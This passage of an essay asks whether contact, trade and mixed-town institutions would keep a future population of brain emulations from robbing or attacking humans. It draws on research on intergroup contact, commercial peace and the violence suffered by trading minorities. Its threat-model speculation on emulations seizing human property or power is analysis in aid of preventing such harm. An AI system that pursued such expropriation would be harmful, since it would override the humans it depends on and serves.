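Contact between people of unequal status can still do some good, but the benefit may not last. In an experiment in Mexico that Lowe describes, researchers paired people with supporters of an opposing party for a ten-minute quiz and discussion. They told some participants that both partners' answers would count toward the pair's reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both arrangements made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal status persisted. Communicating by text may help a little. Bond and colleagues cite a study of American students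 in which it made status more equal, perhaps because the students couldn't see one another. Text would do less to hide the difference between partners if one of them took hours to reply.

Cooperation toward a shared goal is also hard to arrange when humans have no jobs. The most plausible shared goal is keeping civilization stable. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans and retired emulations would both care greatly about what follows the era he describes. Retired emulations run slowly and have time to spare, so they may be the easiest for humans to befriend. But they would have less power than working emulations, so their friendship would protect humans less.

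Authorities could support contact or discourage it. Governments could promote mixing, as Hanson recommends, but employers who wanted their teams to keep to themselves would have a reason to discourage it.

### When humans own emulations

At first, the inequality might favor humans. They would own all the hardware and might own the emulations too. Hanson thinks such slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit. It would be most profitable early on, before competition between copies had driven wages down.

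In that period emulations would be the disadvantaged group. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies of how contact with an advantaged group affects members of a disadvantaged one. Across 213,085 people, those with more contact saw slightly less injustice in their group's treatment (a correlation of −0.07), were slightly less inclined to join collective action such as protests (−0.06) and gave slightly less support to policies that would help their group (−0.07).

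If emulations responded similarly, friendly dealings with their owners might make them less likely to rebel. That would be a poor basis for long-term safety, because contact that only made an injustice harder to notice would leave it in place, and emulations that recognized it later might by then have the power to act on it. If an owner mistreated an emulation that was later copied, every copy would remember the mistreatment.

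The human evidence for this calming effect is weak. The links are small, and Reimer and Sengupta estimate that between a quarter and a third of studies would find the opposite. Almost all the evidence comes from surveys taken at one point in time, so the links may arise because activists avoid making friends on the other side. Bad contact may also explain them, since people with more good contact tend to have less bad contact. In the studies that measured both, good contact had little or no link to any of the three outcomes after accounting for bad contact. Bad contact correlated at 0.14 with perceived injustice and 0.11 with collective action. This suggests that protecting emulations from cruel owners would do more to prevent a revolt than giving them friendly ones.

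### Gratitude without respect

In Hanson's summary, once humans have retired and emulations run the economy, emulations feel gratitude but not respect toward humans. One advantage of gratitude over friendship is that emulations could feel it toward humans in general, as the people who made the first emulations, so it would not have to spread from a few individuals to the rest.

But someone can be grateful to people without giving much weight to their wishes. Adult children sometimes take control of an elderly parent's money out of love, and an emulation that is fond of humans might take their property for the same reason.

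More contact might not restore respect. Allport, quoted by Bond and colleagues, warned that acquaintance "may depreciate a person's standing" if it reveals real defects. Emulations with only old memories of humans might remember them as equals, while those that dealt with humans every day would be reminded how slow humans were and how little they could do that emulations could not.

### A better average and a hostile minority

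Even if contact improved emulations' average attitude, the most hostile ones might still endanger humans. To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose attitudes toward humans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and only emulations more than three standard deviations to the hostile side of the average would attack. They would make up 0.135% of the population. If contact improved every emulation's attitude by 0.1 standard deviations, about Lowe's average for humans, the threshold for attacking would be 3.1 standard deviations from the new average, and 0.097% of emulations would still lie beyond it.

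That is a large cut, 28%, for such a small shift. But out of a trillion emulations, about 970 million would still attack, compared with 1.35 billion before. Reducing the number of attackers by 90% would take a shift of about 0.64 standard deviations, well above even the 0.4 that Pettigrew and Tropp found.

Assuming that every attitude shifts equally is also generous. The most prejudiced people tend to avoid contact, and some of those who do have contact come away with a worse opinion. If the average improved by 0.1 while attitudes became 5% more spread out, the share of attackers would rise to about 0.16%.

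Contact would probably do more to increase the number of defenders. Suppose every emulation whose attitude is better than the average before contact would help humans against an attack. The same shift of 0.1 raises their share from 50% to 54%, or 40 billion more emulations out of a trillion. The threat of resistance on that scale might deter attackers whom contact had not won over.

The calculation so far treats emulations as separate individuals, but copies of one person would share much of their outlook. Suppose the trillion emulations belong to 1,000 clans of a billion each, and each clan shares one attitude. The chance that at least one clan lies beyond the threshold is then about 74% before the shift and 62% after it. If there are any attackers, there are at least a billion of them, and they trust one another more than members of most families do.

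In practice, copies of the same person would come to differ, and nobody would choose the original thousand people at random. Hanson also expects the law to hold clans liable for what their members do, which would give a clan reason to control its own extremists, though this would help little if the whole clan was hostile. Starting from so few people also makes hostility easier to prevent. It would be feasible to interview a thousand people carefully before scanning them and to turn away those who seemed to despise other people, whereas nobody could judge the attitudes of a trillion separate minds.

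## Whether trade keeps states from fighting

If emulations had selfish reasons to leave humans alone, nobody would have to judge the attitudes of a trillion minds. Trade might give them such reasons, as writers have long hoped it does for states. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) opens with a passage from the eighteenth-century French philosopher Montesquieu, who wrote that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace." He reasoned that two trading nations come to depend on each other because one wants to buy and the other wants to sell.

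In 1795 Immanuel Kant named trade as one foundation of lasting peace, alongside republican government and international law. His proposal did not require anyone to become a better person. According to *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett 2001), the prospects for peace are good as long as even bad people can calculate their own interests.

The English journalist Norman Angell took the argument further shortly before the First World War. He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who plundered a rich country would destroy much of the wealth he wanted to seize. Angell claimed only that war would be unprofitable, though people often remember him as saying that it had become impossible.

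The modern version of this idea, which political scientists call the commercial peace, is that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely. Its main opponents are realists, who think states care above all about power and security. They argue that a state that depends on another country is vulnerable to it, and may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both views.

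### How trade could prevent a war

The most familiar mechanism is that states risk losing trade if they fight, because war usually interrupts it. Most of the gains from that trade go to private firms and their workers, while the government decides whether to fight, so leaders need a reason to care about the loss. Exporters and investors may lobby for peace, or leaders may worry about tax revenue. But in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on trade and war, the political scientist Benjamin Fordham notes that some domestic groups gain when trade with a particular country stops, and may encourage a quarrel with it for that reason.

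Conquest may also yield less than trade. An army can take over an oil field, but it would have trouble taking over a software industry, whose workers can leave or do their jobs badly. The political scientist Stephen Brooks adds that companies can now buy assets abroad that their governments would once have had to conquer. Still, some twentieth-century occupiers extracted a good deal from the countries they held.

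Finally, trade and investment may help states avoid wars that start by mistake. Two governments in a dispute would usually both do better to settle than to fight, but each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, and each knows that the other does too. A threat is easier to believe when making it costs the country money. If a leader's threat frightens investors into pulling their money out, and the leader repeats it anyway, the other side learns that the leader is serious.

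In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) think these costly signals matter more than lost trade. They consider capital as well as goods, because global capital markets are far larger than trade. They think the fear of losing trade or capital may deter an occasional minor clash but will typically fail to prevent military disputes. One reason to believe this is that an opponent can exploit the fear by making larger demands of a government that obviously dreads a break in trade.

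### When an attack pays

A simple rule can combine lost trade with the gains and costs of conquest. An attack pays when

pR − C > T/(1 − d)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, R is the value of the prize and C is the cost of fighting. T is the yearly gain from trade that war would end, and d is the weight the attacker gives to next year relative to this one. The right-hand side is the value of all the trade to come: T this year, d times T next year, d² times T the year after, and so on forever.

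Suppose p is 0.9, R is 100, C is 20 and d is 0.95. The attack is then worth 70. If trade brings in 5 a year, all future trade is worth 100, so peace is the better choice. If trade brings in only 2 a year, it is worth 40, so attacking is better. The two options are worth the same when trade brings in 3.5 a year.

The result also depends on how much of the prize survives an attack and how heavily the leader weighs the future. If plunder wrecked the prize, as Angell expected, and reduced its value to 40, the attack would be worth only 16, and a trade gain of 1 a year would be enough to prevent it. But a leader who gave next year only 90% of the weight of this year would value a trade gain of 5 a year at 50, and would attack.

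T should include only gains that the attacker could not get elsewhere. If a country gains 5 a year from trade with its neighbor but could recover 3 of that by trading with others, it would lose only 2 a year by going to war, which in the example is too little to keep the peace.

The rule assumes that a failed attack brings no loss beyond C and that trade ends completely and forever. It also assumes that the attacker knows all the numbers, so it leaves out costly signals, which matter only when somebody might be mistaken.

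### The statistical dispute

Oneal and Russett used records of nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. For each pair, they divided the trade between the two countries by each country's GDP and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country is freer to use force. Peace also encourages trade, so a simple link between the two would be weak evidence that trade prevents fighting. They therefore tested whether a pair's trade over the previous seven years helped to predict a fatal dispute, one that killed at least one soldier, after accounting for the pair's disputes over the same years. They also controlled for democracy, alliances, distance and relative power, among other things.

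For two neighbors with little trade (the 10th percentile among neighbors), the estimated chance that a fatal dispute would begin in a given year was 0.86%. With high trade (the 90th percentile), it was 0.58%, a reduction of 32%. The reduction for all military disputes, including mere threats, was 20%. These reductions are useful but would not make anyone safe. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one fatal dispute would be about 58% with little trade and 44% with high trade.

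Other research has found the opposite. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied the years from 1870 to 1938. The data had 14,341 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year, and included 270 military disputes and 14 wars. Low or moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence was associated with more. Perhaps countries that deal with each other constantly have more to quarrel about. Barbieri found no effect on wars, though only a very large effect would be detectable with 14 wars.

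In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), Russett and Oneal, who argue that trade promotes peace, applied their critics' methods to data from 1950 to 1992. They found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs of states. Trade did reduce disputes among neighbors and among pairs that included a major power, which account for the great majority of disputes. Focusing on those pairs is reasonable, because distant minor powers such as Bolivia and Mongolia would be at peace whether or not they traded. But the finding grew stronger as Russett and Oneal replaced their critics' measures with their own, so it depends partly on choices that experts dispute.

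*Globalization and Peace*, a review of the field by Schneider and Barbieri (1999), found that the newest mathematical models of the time predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, and in one case a harmful one, while much of the statistical work found that trade directly reduced conflict.

Martin and colleagues offered a way to reconcile some of these results. In their model, two countries negotiate over a dispute, and each knows its own prospects in a war better than the other does. Each is tempted to bluff for concessions. The less they would lose by fighting, the more tempting the bluff becomes and the more often talks break down. Trade between the two gives them more to lose, which makes war less likely, but trade with the rest of the world makes war between them more likely, because a country with many partners can more easily do without any one of them.

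They tested this on more than 220,000 observations from 1950 to 2000, counting anything from a display of force to a full war as a conflict. Both predictions held, mainly for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart. In 2000, such a pair had an average 4.46% chance of conflict in a year. The estimated chance would have been 4.81% if trade between the two countries had returned to its 1970 level, 3.41% if their trade with everyone else had, and 3.67% if both had. By this estimate, three decades of globalization raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth.

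The evidence on states' trade with the rest of the world is stronger than the evidence on trade between two particular states. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of states only with itself over time, they could no longer detect that trade between the two made war less likely. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict, which is plausible. Trade with a neighbor probably makes war with it somewhat less likely, and this benefit shrinks as the neighbor becomes easier to replace as a trading partner.

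### Expected trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about the trade they have. Under the decision rule, these expectations could determine whether a country attacks. A country that gains 5 from trade this year but expects only 2 a year after that values its trade at 43. This is less than the 70 it would gain by attacking, so it would attack while trade was still high. A country that gains nothing this year but expects 5 a year from next year values its trade at 95 and stays at peace.

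A state that doubts its supplier may also try to become less dependent on it. The supplier may see this as a sign of hostility and try to reduce its own dependence, which can deepen the first state's fear. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and reports that 86.7% of them support the theory. In a review for McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, Fordham raises the serious objection that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. He therefore left out great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Rising trade may have helped keep those two at peace, but Copeland's method could not detect such an effect.

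Fordham nevertheless accepts the central idea and regards it as an improvement on the older liberal argument rather than an alternative to it. Any trade a country loses through war is future trade. Earlier researchers used current trade as a stand-in because they could measure it.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, after an American oil embargo, seems to fit the theory well, but many of the Japanese leaders who chose war thought they would probably lose it. Fordham points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising people in charge, and that different leaders might have chosen differently.

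Oneal and Russett tried to test Copeland's claim statistically by assuming that leaders expect past trends to continue. They compared three imaginary pairs of neighbors whose trade ended at the same level. The yearly risk of a fatal dispute was 0.58% where trade had been steady, 0.61% where it had risen and 0.55% where it had fallen. This is the opposite of what Copeland predicted, though the differences are tiny. The test is also weak, because the pair with falling trade had traded more over the whole seven years, which could itself have made it more peaceful, and because an embargo can ruin a country's expectations without any earlier decline. An early study by the same two researchers found the greatest benefit where trade was both high and rising.

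### Trade between enemies, and trade as a weapon

In *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999), Jack Levy and Katherine Barbieri point out that most liberals and realists assume serious conflict ends or sharply reduces trade between the two sides. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist at MIT, found in a 2021 study that states often keep trading with their wartime enemies. In *The paradox of wartime commerce*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, she argues that governments adjust this trade to get the most benefit for their own economies while giving the enemy as little military advantage as possible.

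The statistics also show that conflict reduces trade without ending it. Martin and colleagues estimate that trade between two countries drops more than 35% below its normal level in the year of a conflict and takes about 17 years to recover. The two countries' trade with everyone else hardly changes. Many of these conflicts were minor, so a full-scale war presumably reduces trade more.

Leaders who foresee this have less reason to keep the peace. If war permanently destroyed only a third of the trade worth 5 a year in the earlier example, the loss would be about 33 instead of 100, and an attack worth 70 would bring a net gain of about 37.

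States can also use dependence as a weapon. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global finance and communications run through a few central points, such as the systems that banks use to send payments. A state with legal authority over one of these points can watch who deals with whom, or cut an opponent off. The threat of a cutoff might prevent an attack, but it might also start a conflict, because a state that fears being cut off has a reason to leave the network early or fight for control of it.

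The weaker side can sometimes use trade as a weapon too. Victor Cha, another political scientist, argues that China's neighbors could deter it from using trade to coerce them if they all worked together.

### The First World War

Critics of the theory that trade discourages war usually begin with 1914, when Europe's powers went to war after decades of growing trade. Britain and Germany fought each other despite being major trading partners.

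Those who hold that trade restrains war have two main replies to the example of the First World War. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in the part of Europe with the weakest economic ties, and that alliances then drew in the powers that traded heavily. Those powers had generally settled their own crises without bloodshed in the preceding decades. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argue that trade had grown because transport became cheaper, not because governments had opened their markets, so the period is a poor test of whether free markets bring peace.

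The first reply is good history, but it concedes that even if trade had kept Britain and Germany at peace in earlier crises, it was not enough to keep them out of a war that started elsewhere. Trade can even pull countries into a war. Fordham notes in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable that a state may fight a third party that threatens a valuable trading partner, and cites his own research on exports and American entry into the First World War.

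Another explanation, from Copeland, is that Germany's leaders went to war because they feared both Russia's growing power and losing access to markets and raw materials. Miscalculation probably mattered as well, since few leaders foresaw how long and costly the war would be. In the example, if the true cost of fighting were 60 instead of 20, the attack would be worth only 30, and trade of 2 a year would be enough to prevent it, but only if the attacker knew the true cost.

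### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it sold most of its exported gas to Europe. That August, Copeland (2022) wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* that Russian and Chinese threats seemed to show the limits of economic interdependence as a force for peace.

A defender of the view that trade discourages war can answer that Russia and Ukraine had been loosening their economic ties for eight years before the 2022 invasion. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine stopped selling it engines for warships and helicopters, and other trade between them shrank. By 2022 Russia had already suffered much of the economic loss that a break with Ukraine would cause.

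Russia's trade with the rest of Europe was worth far more, but it could deter an invasion only if Russian leaders expected to lose that trade. Sanctions after 2014 had been fairly mild, and European buyers were also slow to stop buying from Russia after 2022. Johnson (2023) writes in *American Firms Should Leave China* that the European Union paid Russia €140 billion between March 2022 and March 2023 and was very reluctant to give up its energy. Russian gas even crossed Ukraine until January 2025, according to the Foreign Affairs essay, and Russian oil still did in early 2026.

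This defense preserves the theory but makes it less reassuring. Trade does not deter a seller if its buyers can't bring themselves to stop buying, and buyers find stopping hardest when they depend most on the seller.

Each side eventually used the other's economic dependence against it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major banks off from international payments, and Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Europe, but these measures did not end the war. Russian leaders seem to have expected a quick victory, so they may have misjudged both their chance of success and how much they would lose by fighting.

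Defenders can also say, correctly, that one war does not refute a claim about probabilities, since a one-third reduction in risk would still leave many wars. For the same reason, nobody should rely on trade alone to prevent a particular war.

Researchers have recently shifted their attention from how much countries trade to how much they would lose if they stopped. Grinberg warns that American officials who assume trade ends when war begins will overestimate the leverage China would have in a crisis, and may cut ties at great expense without making the United States much safer. By some measures, including those Michael-David Mangini and Stephen Chaudoin published in 2026, interdependence has not risen since the late twentieth century. If so, the world's large volume of trade protects against war less than it appears to.

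### From states to emulations

The decision rule should apply to any group that weighs gains against losses, including emulations. The finding about trade with the rest of the world is probably the most relevant, because emulations would do most of their business with one another, and each could therefore resemble a country with many other trading partners. Humans might sell them a lot and still be easy to replace.

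The prospects for peace could be even worse if Copeland's argument applies to emulations. Emulations that expected humans to have less and less to offer might place very little value on future trade with them, even while current trade was thriving.

Some of the more hopeful findings may also apply to emulations. Emulations that traded profitably with particular humans would have a reason to defend them against other emulations, as states sometimes defend their trading partners. Costly signals could help humans judge which threats were serious. But such signals prevent war by helping two sides reach a settlement, and a side that cannot defend itself may have to accept whatever terms the other offers.

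The greatest difference is that states trade goods each side still needs, and nobody expects either side to become useless. Even a poor, weak country has workers, land and resources that others may want for generations. The evidence from states therefore comes from relationships in which T might fall but was unlikely to fall permanently to almost nothing.

Emulations might also be much stronger than humans. In the example, an attacker certain to win without losses would gain 100 instead of 70, which would cancel out trade worth 5 a year. Oneal and Russett found that fatal disputes were 71% less likely when one neighbor was about 50 times as powerful as the other than when the two were nearly equal, but this doesn't show that the weaker side is safe. The usual explanation for the difference is that the strong state doesn't need to use force and the weak one can't usefully do so. If the weak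 state hands over what the strong one demands, no soldier dies and no fatal dispute is recorded. Emulations could take everything humans own in the same way, without a fatal dispute.

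## Trade and violence between groups in the same towns

Humans in Hanson's scenario are more like a minority in a mixed town than like a state. Such a minority may be wealthy, outnumbered and unable to defend itself, while a state usually has an army and a border. Many such minorities have suffered despite trading heavily with their neighbors. Mobs or governments repeatedly robbed, expelled or killed Chinese merchants in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe, though all were important to commerce. Other minorities lived beside their trading partners for centuries with little violence. The economist Saumitra Jha has tried to explain the difference.

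### When it pays to attack a neighbor

*Trading for peace* (Jha 2018) models a town with two groups. Locals have most of their property, skills and contacts in the town. Outsiders, such as immigrant traders, have ties elsewhere and lose less by leaving. In each period, people decide whether to stay, whether to produce something to sell, and whether to attack the person they happen to meet. Both sides lose something from violence, but the winner takes the loser's profits. In the case that matters most here, the locals are stronger.

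A local gains from attacking under nearly the same condition as a state does: pR − C > T/(1 − d). In a town, however, an attack may drive the victim away for good, so T is the yearly income the attacker loses when the victim leaves. T is positive if the two supply different things that each wants, as it is between trading states. It is negative if they compete, because the attacker earns more after the victim leaves.

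In the earlier example, the attack was worth 70, and trade worth 5 a year was enough to prevent it. Suppose the victim is instead a competitor whose departure would raise the attacker's income by 1 a year. With d at 0.95, that adds 20, making the attack worth 90. For a more patient attacker, with d at 0.98, it adds 50. Patience therefore makes violence between competitors more tempting, even though it helps keep the peace between trading partners. It also makes outsiders better targets than local competitors, because outsiders are easier to drive out.

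Complementarity protects outsiders only while locals can't seize or copy what makes the outsiders useful. A strong local can seize land or machines, and can learn an ordinary trade. In Jha's model, patient locals will pay a one-time cost to copy the outsiders' service, because they benefit from it every year afterward. The two groups then compete, and T turns negative. A large trading network is safer, because nobody can seize its relationships and building a rival network is very expensive.

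The risk of violence also depends on who gets the gains from trade. A few outsiders without rivals can charge high prices, which makes them richer targets and leaves locals with less to lose from ending trade. In a crisis, locals may then plunder them. Competition among the outsiders reduces this danger, as do taxes, charity and joint businesses.

Finally, the victims must be able to leave or stop working. If they can do neither, an attacker can rob them and keep trading with them, so T is close to zero however useful they are.

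### Hindus and Muslims in the old ports

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) tested these ideas on the towns of South Asia. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created an enormous textile market there, which non-Muslims could not enter. The Muslim trading network was too large for Hindus to copy, but any Muslim could join it by following the pilgrim routes. Muslim traders therefore competed with one another, which gave Hindus better prices. Traders who felt threatened in one port could sail to another.

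People at the time understood that they could gain from hosting traders of another religion. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage center of Somnath and killed a great many people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple nevertheless granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the nearby port. They did so because they knew a colony of Muslim traders would bring in tax revenue.

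By the early eighteenth century, European competition had ended Muslim dominance, and many of the ports had declined. Jha identified 59 towns that had traded directly overseas before then, independently of Europeans, and compared them with other towns that existed in 1901. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the old ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, against about 40% of the other towns. After adjusting for geography and political history, Jha found the ports had about a fifth as many riots as the other towns. From 1950 to 1995, the ports had about half as many riots as similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, both of which are usually associated with more violence.

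Muslim traders may have chosen towns where people were already tolerant, so Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline to check. Storms made sheltered inlets valuable to ships, and there is no obvious reason why an inlet would make people tolerant. Estimates based only on these natural harbors also pointed to fewer riots, but they were imprecise, especially for whether a town had any riot. The raw numbers are also less striking. Of 53 towns that had natural harbors but never became medieval ports, nine had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports. The 53 towns had 49 riots in total, far more than the ports, but Jha's averages imply that at least 33 of them happened in a single town.

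Other comparisons support Jha's explanation more clearly. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907, long after Muslims had lost their advantage, were no more peaceful than other towns, so being a port can't by itself explain why the medieval ports had fewer riots. Silt had closed 13 of the medieval ports to ships by 1901, and these also had fewer riots, so continuing trade can't be the reason either. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the trade by carrying goods in short stages, had no fewer riots than other towns. Towns where the Mughal emperors had set up mints, and where Hindus and Muslims had probably competed for official patronage, had about twice as many.

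Thirteen silted ports is a small sample, and newspapers may have missed riots in small towns. Even so, complementarity explains this pattern better than wealth, trade in general or long acquaintance does.

### What kept the peace after the trade had gone

Jha credits organizations and customs that developed around the trade, some of which kept each group to its own work. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community, and in some ports Hindus who went to sea lost their caste, which left shipping to Muslims. In Gujarat, in western India, the taboo on going to sea became common only when Muslim dominance of the sea trade was already weakening. Jha suggests people may have adopted it in response to growing competition.

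Other institutions shared the gains from trade or helped in a crisis. Merchant guilds and interreligious bodies organized boycotts and joint petitions when somebody powerful threatened one group. Hindus and Muslims formed joint businesses, and Muslim traders paid for waterworks and even Hindu temples.

The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Gujarati Hindus, still have such an organization. Their spiritual leader can influence which trades they enter. One Bohra recalled that the leader had refused his brother permission to sell food instead of hardware. Bohras also fund clinics that serve their neighbors, and help people of other faiths after disasters and riots. The port of Surat was their headquarters for much of the nineteenth century. When riots spread across Gujarat in 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmadabad, an old center of Muslim political patronage. Surat, less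 than 140 miles away and with a similar share of Muslims, was far calmer.

Jha also analyzed a 2005 survey of nearly 15,000 urban households. In districts whose headquarters was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18% of the population but almost 40% of small traders. They were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbors, and they were seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other urban areas to report serious conflict where they lived. This fits Jha's account, though it doesn't show that the institutions caused the peace. The survey also shows that Muslims in these places still did specialized work that others wanted, even though their original advantage had gone.

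The host of the podcast Rocking Our Priors asked Jha whether storytelling and vilification might matter more than economics. Hindu nationalist songs hardly mention economic competition, and few Muslims pass India's competitive civil service exams, yet Hindu nationalism is strong. This is a good objection to treating competition as the source of all hatred, but a weaker one to the comparison between towns, since a national movement might determine when riots spread while local ties determine which towns resist them. Even so, most of the medieval ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995, and several had their first after 1980, as Hindu nationalism gained strength.

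### Jews as a useful minority

Research on violence against Jews in Europe helps show when usefulness stops protecting people. Jews were more literate than most of their neighbors, and many worked as lenders, traders or officials. Laws against lending at interest kept many Christians from competing with Jewish lenders.

When the Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, many Christians blamed the Jews. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, compared death rates and persecutions city by city. The plague made persecution more likely overall, but the cities that lost the most people were less likely to persecute. They attribute this to complementarity. Presumably survivors in the worst-hit cities had the greatest need for their remaining lenders and traders. Among cities with similar death rates, persecution was less likely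 where Jews played an important economic role, and more likely where people were readier to believe conspiracy theories.

Competition could remove the protection that trade gave. Jha describes research by the economists Becker and Pascali on Germany after the Reformation. Protestant areas relaxed their laws against lending at interest in the sixteenth century, which let Protestants compete with Jewish lenders, and violence against Jews increased there. There was less violence in Catholic areas, which kept their laws. Religion may also have contributed directly, since Martin Luther wrote ferocious attacks on Jews.

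In Spain, Jews served as administrators and tax collectors and paid the crown for protection. King Juan I died in 1390, leaving a child as his heir, and the next year riots spread from Seville and killed thousands of Jews. Many survivors converted to Christianity, often because they were forced to. The converts kept their education and skills, so Spain's rulers had less need of those who remained Jewish. Jha thinks this reduced need helped bring about the expulsion of 1492.

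Paying for protection has another weakness. If a ruler can't tell whether a minority is short of money or holding back, the ruler has a reason to let a mob attack now and then, to remind the minority that it needs the protection.

Political turmoil endangered Jews even where they remained useful. Jha summarizes a study by Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya of anti-Jewish violence between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live. Political instability increased the violence, but crop failures and other brief economic shocks did not when politics stayed calm.

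Debt may help explain this. After a bad harvest, a lender can give a farmer more time to pay, because both expect to do business again next year. If nobody knows who will be in charge next year, the lender has less reason to wait and the farmer has less reason to protect the lender. The debt also gives the farmer a motive for violence, because the farmer may not have to repay it if the lender is killed or driven out.

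A government under threat can make the same choice. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled almost 80,000 South Asians from Uganda while facing an invasion from Tanzania. The expulsion badly damaged the country's commerce.

The Ottoman port of Salonica welcomed Jewish refugees from Spain, whose trading contacts in western Europe were hard for local Muslims to copy. Jews lived there in relative peace for about four centuries. But in 1943, when the city belonged to Greece, German occupiers deported almost all of its Jews to death camps. The Jews' good relations with their neighbors gave the occupiers no reason to spare them. Humans could face the same danger from emulations that had never dealt with them.

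### Humans among emulations

Humans would meet Jha's conditions for a while at most. The first emulations would need humans, who would own the hardware and know how to keep it running. But scanning can copy human skills more completely than any apprenticeship. An emulation of a surgeon would have all her training on its first day, and so would every copy of it. Spain's rulers found replacements for their Jewish officials partly through forced conversion, and emulation could supply replacements for humans in nearly every profession.

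In Jha's model, people who copy a skill have a reason to drive out those who had it first. Emulations might not need to, because humans who can't compete would soon stop working. But humans would still occupy land and use energy that emulations wanted, so T could be slightly negative even after humans had left the job market.

Most of humans' remaining wealth would be shares, land and computers, which are easy to seize and which Jha expects to attract violence. Human owners might come to resemble a creditor minority, collecting rent, interest and dividends from emulations that did all the work. Medieval lenders could offer new loans, but once emulations had enough capital of their own, they might see payments to humans purely as a cost, and could keep the money by getting rid of the owners. The danger would probably be greatest during a political crisis among the emulations.

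Humans could try to share the gains. After riots against the Chinese minority in Malaysia in 1969, the government had state enterprises acquire 30% of the shares in non-Malay firms, to hold for the Malay majority. Jha thinks such policies reduce the incentive for violence, though they can also deepen the division between groups. In 1876, Japan's government abolished the privileges of the samurai, a warrior class that could have resisted by force. But it converted their stipends into bonds that they could use to found banks, which gave former samurai a stake in commerce.

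Some experimental evidence suggests that owning assets can change attitudes toward peace. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade. These voters were four to five percentage points more likely than a comparison group to vote for parties that favored restarting peace talks, and the effects lasted at least a year after they gave up the assets. The voters seem to have learned how much the whole economy stood to gain from peace. But emulations with shares in human-owned firms might learn that they had little to gain from peace with humans.

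Humans also couldn't easily leave Earth, but they might be able to move their money if several emulation cities competed for human investors as Indian ports had competed for traders. That would protect them only while some city still wanted the money. Jha points out that when one place stops accepting a useful minority, the minority's threat to leave becomes weaker everywhere else, which can lead to a wave of violence.

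People who can't leave can sometimes protect themselves by withholding work. After Spain conquered Mexico, indigenous people kept producing cochineal, a valuable red dye made from an insect that a sudden change in the weather could kill. When Spaniards tried to produce it on plantations, the insects died and the workers blamed the weather. The owners couldn't tell whether this was true, so it made more sense to pay indigenous growers to produce it themselves. Jha and Alberto Diaz-Cayeros found that indigenous communities were seven percentage points more likely to survive in places that produced cochineal, and that these places had 61% more people in 1790. To protect themselves this way, humans would need a product that emulations wanted but couldn't make. They would also have to produce it in a way that emulations couldn't easily monitor, which would be hard, since emulations would remember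 how humans avoid work.

### Could the institutions outlast the usefulness?

The old ports offer some hope, because their peace outlasted its original cause by more than two centuries. Humans and emulations could set up joint businesses, charities and councils while humans were still needed, and these might survive by habit or because no single emulation would gain much by leaving. Existing human churches, firms and clubs might also serve, since the first emulations would remember belonging to them and some might want to stay.

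Emulations might adopt a custom that reserved certain work for humans, as the taboo against going to sea reserved shipping for Muslims. But the economist Moritz Schularick, commenting on Jha's 2018 paper, warned that such customs discourage innovation and may prolong prejudice between the groups they separate. An emulation city that dropped the custom would probably grow faster than one that kept it.

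The ports' institutions also developed over many centuries of trade, while humans in Hanson's scenario lose most of their jobs soon after emulations become cheap. When their old trade declined, Muslims in the ports found new ones, so their neighbors still had a practical reason to keep the peace.

Old arrangements between groups have sometimes failed quickly when one group stopped being useful to the other and nothing replaced that usefulness. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, herders used to bring their animals onto farmland after the harvest, and the animals ate the stubble and left manure. Jha (2025), in *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap*, cites research by McGuirk and Nunn showing that climate shocks have made herders arrive while crops are still in the fields. Conflict between herders and farmers has increased as a result, despite their long history of helping each other.

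## What emulations would gain from trade once human labor is worth little

Emulations could eventually do every human job better than humans can. Humans could still have something to sell, because two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything. But this standard economic argument offers humans much less protection than it seems to.

### Why a worse worker can still trade

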